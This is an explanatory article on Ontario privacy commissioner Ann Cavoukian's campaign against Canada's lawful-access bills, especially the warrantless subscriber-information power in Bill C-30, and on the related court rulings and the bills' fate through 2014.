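# Ann Cavoukian's opposition to Canada's lawful-access bills and to Bill C-51 of 2015

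## The bills, the powers they proposed and Cavoukian's office

Ann Cavoukian was the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario from 1997 to 2014. From 2011 she campaigned against a series of federal bills on lawful access, the Canadian government's name for police and intelligence powers to intercept communications and obtain data from service providers. She objected above all to a power to demand subscriber information without a judge's prior approval. Subscriber information identifies a customer of a telecom or internet provider, and includes details such as name, address, phone number and IP address. The best-known version of that power was in Bill C-30 of February 2012. In 2015, after leaving office, Cavoukian criticised Bill C-51, the Anti-terrorism Act, 2015, whose first part let federal bodies share personal information for security purposes.

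Police wanted networks they could tap and quick access to telecom customers' details, and both Liberal and Conservative governments drafted bills to provide them. Cavoukian accepted that police had investigative needs but disputed that those needs justified bypassing the courts.

### A provincial commissioner and federal bills

Cavoukian has a doctorate in psychology from the University of Toronto, where she specialised in criminology and law. She ran a research branch for Ontario's attorney general in the 1980s and joined the commissioner's office in 1987. The commissioner is an officer of the provincial legislature, independent of the government, and oversees compliance with privacy law by Ontario's public bodies, including its police. Criminal law and telecommunications are federal matters, so Cavoukian could write to ministers, publish papers and speak in public about a federal bill,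 but she could not vote on it or delay it.

The bills would nonetheless have added to her office's work. Lonsdale, a law student at Dalhousie University, pointed out in a comment on the lawful-access bills of 2010 that the federal Privacy Commissioner has jurisdiction over the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, but not over provincial forces. Ontario's commissioner would have been responsible for checking how the province's own police used the new powers.

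Cavoukian was known internationally for Privacy by Design, the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system at every stage of its design instead of adding it afterwards. The world's privacy commissioners endorsed the principle at their annual assembly in 2010. Cavoukian adapted the phrase for her campaign against the lawful-access proposals, which she called "surveillance by design".

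### How police could put a name to an IP address

Suppose police investigating a fraud find an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a website's logs. They trace the address to an internet provider, whose records link it to a customer. The police want the customer's name.

Before 2012, police could ask the provider for the information, but the provider was free to refuse. If it did, they could ask a judge for a warrant or a production order, a court order requiring a company or person to hand over documents or data. *Bill C-74* (Valiquet, 2005), a summary written for the Library of Parliament, Parliament's research service, confirms that police could not compel an answer without a warrant or court order.

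It is less clear how often providers answered voluntarily. According to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-30* (Shaw and Valiquet, 2012), they tended to do so only where their service contracts allowed it, and generally only to reduce an imminent danger to life or property. Yet an endnote to that sentence cites a press report that internet providers met almost 95% of the RCMP's requests. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless nearly all of those requests concerned emergencies. If the figure is right, it helps both sides a little. It would mean that police were seldom refused, which weakens the case for a compulsory power, but also that providers were already routinely giving out names with no judge involved.

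The courts had also not settled whether the voluntary route was constitutional. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure, and the Supreme Court had held that they can reasonably expect privacy in information that reveals intimate details of their lifestyle and personal choices. Lower courts disagreed about whether subscriber information reveals such details. Shaw and Valiquet listed eight decisions that found no reasonable expectation of privacy in it and four that found one.

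When police had to go to a judge, the outcome depended on which of two legal thresholds applied. Reasonable grounds to suspect requires a reasonable possibility that someone has committed or will commit an offence, while reasonable grounds to believe requires a reasonable probability. A general production order, which could cover any type of information, required grounds to believe. Grounds to suspect were enough for some narrower powers, such as an order for telephone call logs or a warrant for a tracking device. In *Legislative Summary of Bill C-50*, Valiquet (2010) explains that a greater invasion of privacy generally calls for a stricter test, though he adds that no clear line divides the two tests in theory. In the fraud example, an officer who holds the logs of a completed fraud should be able to show grounds to believe, but an officer with only a tip that somebody may be planning one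 might be able to show only grounds to suspect.

A name obtained in this way is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it identifies the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. The Federal Court relied partly on that uncertainty when it refused to order disclosure of the names behind accounts used to download copyrighted music, a case Valiquet discussed in 2005.

### From the 2005 bill to the 2010 bills

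The Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police had been asking since 1995 for a law that would make every telecom provider able to carry out interceptions. The government held a public consultation in 2002, which drew more than 300 submissions, and a Liberal minority government introduced Bill C-74, the Modernization of Investigative Techniques Act, in November 2005. The bill had two parts, which stayed together in each of the government's later versions. The first, interception capability, required providers to build equipment and software into their networks so that authorities could intercept communications. The second gave authorities access to subscriber information without a warrant. Valiquet reports that the public safety department compared this information to what anyone could find in a telephone directory. That comparison fits a name and a home number, but it fits badly with the IP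 addresses and mobile device serial numbers also on the list, since directories don't print them.

Bill C-74 died two weeks later, when an election was called. Marlene Jennings, a Liberal member of Parliament, twice reintroduced its contents as a private member's bill, without success. In June 2009 Stephen Harper's Conservative government introduced two bills. Bill C-47 repeated the main provisions of C-74, and Bill C-46 added new investigative powers to the Criminal Code. That October, Jennifer Stoddart, then the federal Privacy Commissioner, wrote to a House of Commons committee about both bills (*Letter regarding the Commissioner's initial analysis on the privacy implications*, 2009). She observed that some production orders would require only suspicion where the law had required belief, and that access to subscriber information would have no evidence threshold. Police could have obtained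 that information without investigating a crime. Both bills died at the end of 2009, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

The 2010 bills followed in the next session.

- **Bill C-50** dealt mainly with wiretaps. A judge who authorised an interception could issue related warrants, such as a search warrant, at the same time. Police could record the numbers dialled to and from a telephone without a warrant in an emergency, and in terrorism and organised-crime cases a tracking warrant could last a year instead of 60 days. The bill also added some controls: governments would have had to publish annual figures on emergency interceptions made without a judge's approval, and to notify the people intercepted.
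- **Bill C-51 of 2010** would have created orders to preserve data, and production orders for data about the routing of messages and the location of people and things. It was identical to C-46 of 2009 except that it left out provisions on offences against children, according to Valiquet and Simonds (2011), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-51*.
- **Bill C-52** held the two powers inherited from 2005, interception capability and warrantless access to subscriber information. Shaw and Valiquet (2011), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-52*, count eleven kinds of identifier that police could have demanded.

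None of the three had reached second reading, the first full debate on a bill, when Parliament dissolved for an election in March 2011.

### What Bill C-30 contained

Public Safety Minister Vic Toews introduced Bill C-30 on February 14, 2012, under the short title Protecting Children from Internet Predators Act. It combined most of the contents of the 2010 bills into one bill.

In the fraud example, C-30 would have required the provider to give police the customer's name and address in response to a written request containing the IP address, without a judge's approval. A provider that refused could have been fined up to $250,000. The police would have had to pay the provider for the service. Only designated staff could have made these requests, and each agency could have designated at most 5% of its employees, or five people if it had 100 employees or fewer. In an emergency, any police officer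 could have asked.

Police could make a request for any police function, including the enforcement of provincial or foreign law, whereas C-74 had allowed requests only in the course of an investigation. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency, and the Commissioner of Competition could also use the power within their own mandates. Agencies could use the information only for the original purpose or a consistent one, unless the customer had consented to other uses. Shaw and Valiquet considered this limit weak because a provider could write such consent into its standard contract, which customers have no chance to negotiate.

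On interception, the bill left the existing rule alone. Police still needed legal authorisation, usually a judge's warrant, to listen to a call or read a message. What changed was the network. Since 1996 only wireless voice companies had been obliged to have equipment that permitted interception, and C-30 extended the duty to telecom providers in general, internet providers among them. They would have had to be able to:

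- isolate one person's communications from everyone else's;
- separate the data about a message from its content, and link the two again;
- let several agencies intercept several users at once.

A provider had to decrypt intercepted messages if it already could, but did not have to develop new ways to do so. After an 18-month transition, the duty applied when a company bought new equipment or installed new software. The minister could order a company to comply sooner, but would then have to compensate it. Providers with fewer than 100,000 subscribers were exempt for three years if they supplied a physical point where agencies could connect.

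The preservation powers were proposed because electronic evidence disappears easily. A police officer with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence could demand, without asking a judge, that a provider keep specified data for 21 days. A judge could order the same for up to 90 days. Either way, police still needed a warrant or production order to see the data. These powers were much narrower than the data retention laws of some other countries, which made providers store records about all their customers.

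The new production orders covered transmission data (the origin, destination, time, duration and size of a communication, without its content) and tracking data. Both kinds of order required a judge's approval but only suspicion as grounds. Police needed reasonable grounds to believe before they could follow a person's movements in real time through a phone, but suspicion was enough to obtain location records that the phone company already held.

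The main safeguard for subscriber information was an audit after the fact. Officers had to record their reasons for each request and what they received. The head of each agency had to check regularly that its requests followed the law, and report the findings to the responsible minister and to an outside body. That body was the federal Privacy Commissioner for the RCMP and the Security Intelligence Review Committee for CSIS. For provincial and municipal police, it was the provincial official responsible for privacy, which in Ontario meant Cavoukian. Not every provincial commissioner had the power to conduct these audits. Stoddart had already told Parliament that her office could not promise proper auditing of the similar scheme in C-47 with the resources it had, and that a review after the fact comes too late for the person whose privacy the police have breached.

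### How Bill C-30 differed from Bill C-52

The two Library of Parliament summaries show four changes to the rules on subscriber information.

| | Bill C-52 (2010) | Bill C-30 (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers available without a warrant | Eleven: name, address, telephone number, email address, IP address, local service provider identifier, mobile identification number, electronic serial number, international mobile equipment identity (IMEI) number, international mobile subscriber identity (IMSI) number, SIM card number | Six: name, address, telephone number, email address, IP address, local service provider identifier |
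| Content of a written request | No express duty to supply identifying information | Police must supply "identifying information", which regulations would define |
| Emergency requests | Form not specified | Oral or written |
| Internal audit reports to the minister | Only matters that the agency head thought the minister should know about | Findings of every audit |

The five identifiers that C-30 dropped all belong to mobile devices and their SIM cards. The privacy-law blog that reprinted a newspaper article by Cavoukian as *Ontario Commissioner on lawful access (actually, "expanded surveillance")* (2011) had pointed out a day earlier that police in London had equipment that could pick up the identifiers of every phone in an area. The blog argued that with a power like the one in C-52, police could scan a lawful protest and then ask the phone companies who had been there.

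C-30 reduced that risk but did not clearly end it. Its shorter list limited what a provider had to give police. Regulations that did not yet exist would determine what police could give the provider, and the Library's account does not rule out regulations that would let an officer submit a phone's identifier and ask for a name.

C-30 made two smaller changes to the powers taken from C-51 of 2010. It allowed 90-day preservation demands for offences under foreign law, and it omitted a clause stating that people could commit hate propaganda offences by any means of communication. Both versions let police obtain a name without showing a judge any evidence, which was the feature that mattered most to Cavoukian.

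### The bills in order, 2005 to 2015

Bill numbers start again with each session of Parliament, which is why two unrelated bills in this history are both called C-51.

- **November 15, 2005:** Bill C-74, the Modernization of Investigative Techniques Act. Died the same month.
- **2007 and 2009:** Bills C-416 and C-285, Jennings's private member's versions of C-74. Neither passed.
- **June 18, 2009:** Bills C-46 and C-47. Died December 30, 2009.
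- **October 29 and November 1, 2010:** Bill C-50, then Bills C-51 and C-52. Died March 26, 2011.
- **February 14, 2012:** Bill C-30. The government withdrew it in 2013.
- **November 20, 2013:** Bill C-13, the Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act. Became law in December 2014.
- **January 30, 2015:** Bill C-51 of 2015, the Anti-terrorism Act, 2015, which contained the Security of Canada Information Sharing Act (SCISA). Became law in June 2015.

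## Cavoukian's case against the lawful-access bills

Cavoukian made her fullest case in an open letter to Toews and Rob Nicholson, the justice minister, on October 31, 2011. The 2010 bills had died seven months earlier, and Bill C-30 did not yet exist. She criticised the 2010 texts because the government had promised to bring the bills back and press reports suggested that it would barely change them. She recalled in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *2011 Annual Report* (2012) that Toews had provoked her by claiming that subscriber information was no different from what people could find in a phone book. The 22-page letter repeated warnings that her office had been sending to Ottawa since 2002.

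### Why she saw an expansion of surveillance

Cavoukian thought it misleading for supporters of the bills to say that police only wanted to keep the abilities they already had as people moved from telephones to the internet. The data about a landline call amounted to a list of numbers. By 2011 the equivalent data could show which device a person was using, where it was, what the person did online and with whom. Service providers and others kept these records for weeks, months or even years, in a form that computers could search and combine. Easy access to them would therefore give police abilities they had never had with telephones.

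Cavoukian took her main example from an American appeals court ruling on the long-term GPS tracking of a suspect's car. The court observed that a single trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that the same trip followed a few weeks later by a visit to a baby supply store suggests she is pregnant. Cavoukian concluded that the law could no longer treat the data around a message as much less private than its content, and that police should have to meet safeguards comparable to those for a wiretap to obtain either.

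This is a good argument against Bill C-51 of 2010, which let police obtain stored location records on suspicion alone. It applies less directly to the power in Bill C-52, because a name and an IP address don't by themselves record where someone went or what they did. Cavoukian made the further argument she needed in a newspaper article that December. *Data Linking Could Mean "Surveillance by Design"* (2011), a digest from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quotes her description of IP addresses, licence plates and device identifiers as "pointers" to personal information. In the fraud example, the provider's answer lets police put a name to the website's log. How much privacy the customer loses depends on how many other logs police can link to that name. Those logs may show one purchase or several years of browsing.

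### Secrecy, and people who never find out

Police apply for warrants and production orders in closed hearings where nobody argues the other side. Cavoukian accepted that this was necessary, since a suspect with advance notice could destroy the evidence, but she was concerned about what happens afterwards. If the case reaches court, the accused can challenge the search, but the trial seldom deals with the friends, relatives and bystanders whose data police also collected. If police lay no charges, probably nobody outside the investigation learns of the search. People can't complain about a search they don't know about, so oversight that depends on complaints will miss most mistakes. She cited the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States sent to Syria, where he was tortured, after the RCMP had passed on inaccurate information about him.

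Some Canadian judges had already taken a similar view. In 2008 the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered a section of the Criminal Code that allowed wiretaps without a warrant in emergencies. The judge found that the section's lack of any duty to notify the people intercepted was a serious obstacle to its constitutional validity. The judge reasoned that when police break into a house after an emergency call, the occupants at least know that police have been there.

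Cavoukian credited the government with adding notice and annual reporting requirements to Bill C-50 in response to such rulings. But those requirements applied only to emergency wiretaps, not to the other powers in the three bills. Governments had also been careless with the wiretap reports the law already required, some of which appeared several years late.

### Audits without auditors

Cavoukian told the ministers that she could not carry out the audits that Bill C-52 offered in place of a judge's approval, because provincial law gave her no audit powers. Canada's privacy commissioners had jointly asked in March 2011 for a federal commitment to work with the provinces on powers and resources, and by October she had seen no sign of one. She had also written twice to Ontario's attorney general. She doubted that Parliament could constitutionally assign such duties to provincial officials,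 even if they had the powers.

This was her most concrete objection, and probably the hardest to dispute, because it concerned her own job. It was also the easiest to resolve, since Ontario could have amended its statutes and someone could have paid for the auditors. The objection shows that the safeguard in C-52 would not have worked in Ontario as things stood, but it does not show that only a judge could have provided an adequate safeguard.

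Cavoukian insisted on a judge's approval because, she wrote, police would otherwise in effect be issuing their own warrants, for any of their duties. She added that the law already gave them quicker routes than an ordinary application. They could obtain a warrant by telephone, and a provider could choose to help in an urgent case or an investigation of child pornography.

### Interception capability

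Cavoukian did not dispute that a telecom provider should be able to carry out a court-ordered interception. She objected to how Bill C-52 would have ensured this, first because of the cost to providers. The bill would have compensated them for a few things, such as answering requests for subscriber information, but not for the general cost of refitting their networks. A provider that did not comply could have been fined up to $250,000, and each further day would have counted as a new violation. A court could also have ordered it to shut down equipment or not to install new software.

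Cavoukian illustrated the possible expense with a British programme estimated to cost 2 to 13 billion pounds, which the British government had dropped in 2009. The programme was a poor guide to Canadian costs because it included data retention, and Cavoukian herself called it more intrusive. Canadian officials later expected Bill C-30 to cost about $80 million over four years, according to a June 2012 report by ITBusiness.ca, a technology news site, though internet providers still did not know how much of that they would have to pay.

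Her point about encryption was more speculative. She accepted that Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, could apparently go on selling its encrypted service under the bill's limited decryption duty. But she feared that if officials could later write rules demanding a back door, future companies might decide against offering strong encryption.

She had grounds for that fear because the bill left most of the technical requirements to regulations, which ministers can make without a vote in Parliament. Yet she conceded in a footnote that officials were already imposing similar requirements through licence conditions for wireless companies, largely out of Parliament's sight. This suggests that even a vague statute would have made the practice a little more public.

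### What she wanted instead

Cavoukian asked the government to withdraw warrantless access and put subscriber information under the control of the courts. Before ordering a provider to disclose it, a judge would have to be satisfied that:

- there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed or was committing an offence listed in section 183 of the Criminal Code, the list of crimes for which police may seek a wiretap;
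- police would protect the information, especially if it concerned people who were not suspects;
- the intrusion was otherwise in the best interests of the administration of justice.

For production orders and tracking warrants, she proposed a fourth condition, that less intrusive methods were unlikely to be practicable, and she wanted a superior court judge to decide. She also wanted to limit preservation demands and orders to section 183 offences.

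The officer with logs of a completed fraud could still have obtained the name, because fraud is on the section 183 list, but the officer with only a tip could not. These conditions were tighter than the existing rules for a general production order, which required grounds to believe but did not limit police to a list of serious crimes. Cavoukian was therefore asking for more protection on this point than Canadians had before the bills.

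To address the problem of secrecy, Cavoukian proposed the Surveillance and Access Review Agency (SARA), an independent body that would supervise access to communications data and report every year to Parliament and the public. Her office had described the idea to the justice minister in 2005. The law creating SARA would have required police and security agencies to notify people within one year of obtaining their data. Agencies could have waited longer if notice would harm a continuing investigation, or if they could not readily identify or find the person. After five years they would have had to notify everyone they could readily identify, unless SARA agreed that the public interest in secrecy was greater. Providers would have published annual counts of the orders and requests they received and of the people affected.

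SARA could not have been ready quickly, and Cavoukian recognised that the government might not wait for it. In that case, she wanted a public commitment to pass the SARA law alongside the surveillance bills.

Bill C-51 of 2010 protected anyone who volunteered data to police from being sued or prosecuted, provided no law prohibited the disclosure. Cavoukian wanted the protection to apply only to those who had acted reasonably. She also asked for a public cost-benefit study before Parliament decided on interception capability, followed by a parliamentary vote on the detailed requirements. She welcomed the absence of any plan to make providers store records about all their customers and said the government should never introduce one.

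### What she was prepared to accept

The letter was less absolute than some of her later slogans. Cavoukian wrote that surveillance powers could be "invaluable" to police if properly supervised. She welcomed the government's plan to keep applying the wiretap rules to the interception of emails in transit. She also did not oppose Bill C-50 as such. She thought a judge who considered related applications together might better understand how closely police were watching someone, but she worried that the heavier workload could make the scrutiny less careful.

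She also proposed limits on warrantless access in case Parliament insisted on it. Police could use the power only to investigate a defined category of serious crime, such as sexual offences against children, or to prevent an imminent risk of serious bodily harm. They would have to destroy the information when they no longer needed it or a year after notifying the customer, whichever came later. The power would lapse for police in any province whose privacy commissioner could not audit them as thoroughly as the federal commissioner could. In Ontario, this condition would have suspended the power until the province gave Cavoukian the audit powers she lacked.

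### Her claim that security and privacy are compatible

In an article in the National Post on the same day, which *Ontario Commissioner on lawful access (actually, "expanded surveillance")* reprints, Cavoukian wrote that Canadians could and must have greater security and greater privacy "in unison". She developed the idea a year later. Cavoukian (2012), in *Abandon Zero-Sum, Simplistic either/or Solutions*, rejected the assumption that any gain in privacy must cost some security. She regretted having written after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that society should balance public safety against privacy, since the word "balance" suggests that one side rises as the other falls. (Her letter of 2011 had still described the debate as a search for the proper balance.)

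Her best example came from Ontario's casinos, which wanted to recognise gamblers who had asked to be barred. Her office helped develop a face-recognition system that used each person's face to lock a cryptographic key and did not store the face. In a field test, the system identified 90% of the people it should have, compared with 91% without the encryption, and it cut false matches by up to half.

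The casino example shows that good engineering can sometimes remove a conflict, but warrantless access is a different kind of problem. A warrant requirement protects people because some police requests fail, and occasionally a failed request would have led to a criminal. Cavoukian could reply that telephone warrants and emergency disclosures already dealt with urgent cases, so police would lose very little. She may well be right, but deciding that a small loss is worth accepting is still a judgement about balance.

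The same paper describes a 2007 case in which Cavoukian ordered Ottawa and its police to stop collecting personal details from people who sold goods to second-hand shops. A company had built the police a database of more than 250,000 transactions by over 44,000 identifiable people, and officers could search it without a warrant or any suspicion. Almost none of those people had done anything wrong. This case is a better precedent for the bills' subscriber information provisions than the casino case, because the remedy was to stop the collection and destroy the records.

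### The campaign before Bill C-30

Everything Cavoukian said in public before February 14, 2012 was about the 2010 bills or what she expected to replace them. The National Post article summarized the letter's main points in a page and included her objection to the name "lawful access", which she thought should be "expanded surveillance".

A month later she told a conference in Ottawa that the proposals "should scare you". She was tired of hearing that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. *Canada's expanding surveillance 'should scare you'* (Pilieci, 2011) reported that she also said in the speech, "I have no faith in the judiciary anymore." The Supreme Court had just declined to hear a case about a furniture chain that recorded customers' licence plates. An Alberta court had allowed the practice because, in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's later summary, a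 plate number has no direct connection to a specific person.

Her outburst is partly inconsistent with a programme that relied on judges to control the police. She was angry at courts for deciding too narrowly what counts as private, whereas a judge hearing a warrant application would apply a test that Parliament had written. But a judge who thought an IP address no more private than a licence plate might not apply that test very strictly.

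In December 2011 Cavoukian published "Beware of Surveillance by Design" in the Financial Post. The title reversed the phrase "Privacy by Design" because the bills would have made engineers build the means of interception into networks. It describes that requirement well, but it fits warrantless access to subscriber information less well, since that power needed no new equipment.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2012) launched a website, RealPrivacy.ca, on January 12. It offered background on the bills, proposed solutions and a tool for writing to one's member of Parliament. On January 27 Cavoukian held a public symposium at the MaRS Discovery District, a research and business centre in Toronto, and her office broadcast it online. About 300 people attended, according to ITBusiness.ca. The other speakers were:

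- Alan Borovoy and Nathalie Des Rosiers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association;
- Ron Deibert, who headed the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, a group that investigates online censorship and spying;
- John Villasenor, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles;
- John Ibbitson, the Globe and Mail's Ottawa bureau chief;
- David Fraser, a privacy lawyer.

Borovoy admitted that the lawful-access powers might help to catch criminals but said they would sweep up innocent people who had some link to a suspect. Deibert thought police already had more data than they could use and needed better tools to analyse it. Fraser warned that companies would become agents of the state.

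Cavoukian made three demands at the symposium: a warrant requirement for access to private data, a change in the grounds for a warrant from suspicion to belief, and judicial oversight. The first and third overlap a good deal. According to ITBusiness.ca, she also told the audience that the customer data police could compel companies to release would include GPS locations and online searches. If the site reported her correctly, she was wrong about the warrantless power in Bill C-52, whose list of identifiers included neither. Police would have needed a court order under Bill C-51 of 2010 to get location records.

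She did not expect to defeat the legislation. Canadian Lawyer, a trade magazine, reported that she hoped the government would add a warrant requirement before reintroducing it, though she admitted this might be "a long shot".

### What she said about Bill C-30 itself

The government introduced Bill C-30 eighteen days later without the warrant. That day, Cavoukian told the National Post that the bill would create "a gold mine" for hackers, and she scoffed at the idea that encryption would keep them out (Cross, 2012, *Online surveillance bill will be 'a gold mine' for hackers*). Two days later, Charlie Angus, a New Democrat member of Parliament, quoted the remark against Toews in the House of Commons (openparliament.ca). The warning makes more sense for the interception equipment, which an intruder might learn to use, than for subscriber records, because providers already held those and C-30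 did not oblige them to collect more.

Cavoukian then appeared on CBC Radio's phone-in programme Cross Country Checkup on February 19 and on The Agenda, an Ontario public television programme, on February 22. Her office's newsletter, *Time to get smart about Big Data ... ENTER SMARTDATA!* (2012), lists both appearances and a letter of April 4 on "positive solutions" to the bill's privacy problems.

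CIPPIC's *Bill C-30, Protecting Children from Internet Predators Act (February 2012)* (2012), a summary by a public-interest law clinic, noted that C-30 largely repeated the earlier bills. Most of her 2011 criticism therefore still applied, but some of it was weaker because C-30 had a shorter list of identifiers and a stricter rule on internal audit reports.

When Cavoukian presented her annual report on June 4, she called the legislation one of the most invasive threats to privacy and freedom she had met in 25 years. Prime Minister Stephen Harper had already signalled that he was open to amendments, but she urged people not to relax. She also told reporters that the bill would expand her office's work beyond its funding and that she would need more auditors, though she did not want them for this kind of work.

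Her most careful statement on C-30, narrower and more accurate than the argument about hackers, came that autumn in a reply to a Vancouver Sun article that accused privacy commissioners of misunderstanding the bill. In the reply, Denham, Cavoukian and Clayton (2012), the commissioners of British Columbia, Ontario and Alberta, said they had no objection to immediate access to subscriber information in urgent cases. They objected that nobody would have to show that a case was urgent, and that police could use the power for any of their functions, including ones unconnected with crime. They also acknowledged that the bill did not let police read private communications without a warrant.

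The three commissioners also answered an opinion piece by Jim Chu, Vancouver's police chief, who had repeated the phone-book comparison. In their *Letter from Commissioners Elizabeth Denham, Jill Clayton and Ann Cavoukian*, they accepted that police might need new tools as technology changed. But they had repeatedly asked for evidence that the existing law had hindered investigations of serious crimes, such as child exploitation, and police had yet to give them any they found persuasive.

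## The government's case and what became of the powers

Bill C-30 had stalled long before the three commissioners asked for evidence in the autumn of 2012, but its supporters had a better case than its collapse suggests.

### The case for the bills

Parliament wrote the core of Canada's wiretap law in 1974, for telephones. Toews and Nicholson argued that new technology had since made some crimes much easier, especially the distribution of child pornography, and that police needed tools to match. A wiretap warrant is of little use if the provider has no equipment to carry it out. Cavoukian accepted this point, so the two sides differed mainly over the cost and method of providing interception capability.

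Toews defended access to subscriber information by comparing it to the information in a phone book. Police would still need a warrant to read anything the customer had written. Police complained that under the existing law, whether they got subscriber information depended on the provider, and that a refusal or delay in a child-exploitation case could leave a child with an abuser. Toews described court oversight of such requests as "an additional burden on the criminal justice system". Officials added that the United States, Britain and Australia already had similar laws.

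The government's best argument was that C-30 would add controls on police requests for customers' names. When a provider volunteered a name, the Criminal Code did not require the officer to record the request or anyone to audit it. C-30 would have limited who could ask, made officers write down their reasons, and required audits. Anyone who expected providers to keep answering most requests without the bill could reasonably have thought that customers would be better off with it. The argument was weaker because police could still have asked for voluntary help outside the new scheme.

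### Is subscriber information sensitive?

The Supreme Court addressed the phone-book argument in *R. v. Spencer* on June 13, 2014. Saskatoon police had found someone at an IP address sharing child pornography. They asked the internet provider, Shaw, for the customer's name without a court order. Shaw gave them the name of a woman whose brother, Matthew Spencer, lived with her and used her connection.

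The Court held unanimously that the request was a search. It reasoned that police wanted the name in order to link a person to specific things done anonymously online, and that section 8 of the Charter protects that anonymity. No law authorised the search, so it was unconstitutional. The Court said such searches could still be lawful in emergencies or under a reasonable law. It admitted the evidence despite the breach, so Spencer's conviction for possession stood.

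This is very close to what Cavoukian had meant by "pointers". It does not prove that C-30 was unconstitutional, because C-30 would have supplied the legal authority that the Saskatoon police lacked. But after *Spencer*, the government would have struggled to persuade a court that a law requiring neither a judge's approval nor any suspicion was reasonable.

*R. v. Bykovets*, decided on March 1, 2024, concerned an earlier step in police investigations than *Spencer* did. Calgary police were investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor store's website. Moneris, the company that processed the payments, gave them the IP addresses behind the transactions on request. Police then obtained a production order for the customer's name, as *Spencer* required. By five votes to four, the Court held that asking Moneris for the addresses was itself a search, because an IP address is a starting point from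 which a person's whole online life can be traced. The four dissenting judges replied that police could not identify the customer from the address alone and needed a judge's approval to get the name.

The dissent has some force, since the production order had already protected the customer's identity. But the majority also worried about what private companies could reveal by matching an IP address with their own records, the linkage risk Cavoukian described in 2011. In the fraud example, police now generally need a court's approval to request the IP address from a website's operator, as well as to obtain the name.

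### Does the Charter require notice?

Cavoukian's letter had relied on a British Columbia judge's criticism of warrantless emergency wiretaps. The Crown appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled in *R. v. Tse* on April 13, 2012, two months after the government introduced C-30. The case began when a woman received calls from her father, who said kidnappers were holding him for ransom. Police listened in without a warrant and obtained a judge's authorisation about 24 hours later.

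The Court accepted that police may intercept calls without a warrant in such an emergency. But it struck down the section because police never had to tell the people they overheard, who might therefore never be able to challenge the wiretap. The Court said a duty to notify them would solve the problem, though Parliament could choose another means of accountability. It gave Parliament 12 months to act.

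*Tse* confirms Cavoukian's point that a search power can be unconstitutional if searches are kept secret afterwards, but it supports only part of her remedy. She wanted police to notify almost everyone whose communications data they obtained, even under a judge's order, whereas the Court ruled on the interception of private conversations without prior approval. Bill C-50 of 2010 had already included notice of these wiretaps, so the two sides' positions on this narrow point were similar.

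### Had police shown a need?

There was little public evidence for the new powers. Leaked messages showed the Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police asking its members for examples of cases that the powers would have helped, and critics said the search had turned up none. The RCMP's reported success with voluntary requests also weakened the argument. *Spencer* was a child-pornography case of the kind ministers cited, and the Court observed that police had ample information to obtain a production order.

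Better evidence for the police came after they could no longer rely on voluntary disclosure. In November 2014 the Canadian Press reported on an internal federal memo about the effects of *Spencer*. A request that had taken less than a page now took 10 to 20 pages, and the RCMP had dropped some cases because it had too little information for a production order. Some of those cases may have involved real offenders and others may have been weak requests that a judge is supposed to stop, but nobody can tell how many were of each kind without details of the cases. Still, the memo weakens the argument that police would lose very little by going to a judge.

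### How Bill C-30 ended

On February 13, 2012, the day before he introduced the bill, Toews told a Liberal critic in the House of Commons that he could "either stand with us or with the child pornographers". The remark drew wide public attention to what had been a technical dispute. Twitter users mocked Toews by sending him trivial details of their daily lives, and an anonymous account published material from his divorce. In a CBC interview that weekend, Toews seemed surprised to learn that any police officer could use the bill's emergency power.

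Polls that month found between 53% and 66% of Canadians opposed. All the opposition parties and at least three Conservative members of Parliament were against the lawful-access provisions. StopSpying.ca, a coalition led by the internet-rights group OpenMedia, had been organising since June 2011. Small internet providers warned that the cost of new equipment might put them out of business.

On February 11, 2013, Nicholson announced that the government would not proceed with C-30, citing public concern. He said later changes to the Criminal Code would not force providers to disclose subscriber information without a warrant or to build interception capability. The same day, he introduced a separate bill to comply with *Tse*. The bill, which Parliament passed in March, required police to notify people after an emergency wiretap.

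It is hard to measure how much Cavoukian contributed to this. She had made a detailed case before most of the public had heard of the bills, and opposition members quoted her in Parliament. But other commissioners made many of the same criticisms, OpenMedia did the mass organising, and one sentence from Toews damaged his bill more than any of its critics did. No public record shows that ministers changed their minds because of her letter. The result also went beyond what she had expected.

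### Bill C-13 and her letter of May 2014

The government brought back a large part of C-30 nine months later in Bill C-13, the Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act. The bill made it an offence to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, a response to the deaths of teenagers who had suffered online abuse. It also contained C-30's preservation powers and its production orders for transmission and tracking data on suspicion alone. It left out compulsory warrantless access and the requirement for interception capability, as Nicholson had promised.

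On May 16, 2014, Cavoukian wrote to Mike Wallace, the Conservative chair of the Commons justice committee. CBC News' *Cyberbullying bill surveillance powers alarm Ontario privacy watchdog* quotes her attack on "dressing up overreaching surveillance powers in the sheep-like clothing of sanctimony" about child pornography and cyberbullying. She wanted the government to withdraw all of Bill C-13 except the offence concerning intimate images, according to a digest by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CBC also reported, incorrectly, that C-13 would force internet providers to hand over customer information without a warrant. C-30 would have done that, but C-13 encouraged providers to hand it over voluntarily.

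Cavoukian had criticised the immunity clause for voluntary disclosure in 2011. Justice department officials told the committee that the clause "simply codifies" existing law, according to Bob Dechert, a Conservative member, in a hearing published by openparliament.ca. The officials relied partly on *R. v. Ward*, a 2012 ruling in which Ontario's top court had allowed police to use a name that a provider had volunteered.

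Daniel Therrien, the new federal Privacy Commissioner, was not reassured. He told the committee that Canadians expect providers to keep their information confidential unless they consent or police have clear legal authority or a warrant. According to the House of Commons record, he also objected that nobody would have to report how often officials used the new powers. Three days later, *Spencer* superseded *Ward* on whether police needed legal authority to obtain an internet customer's name.

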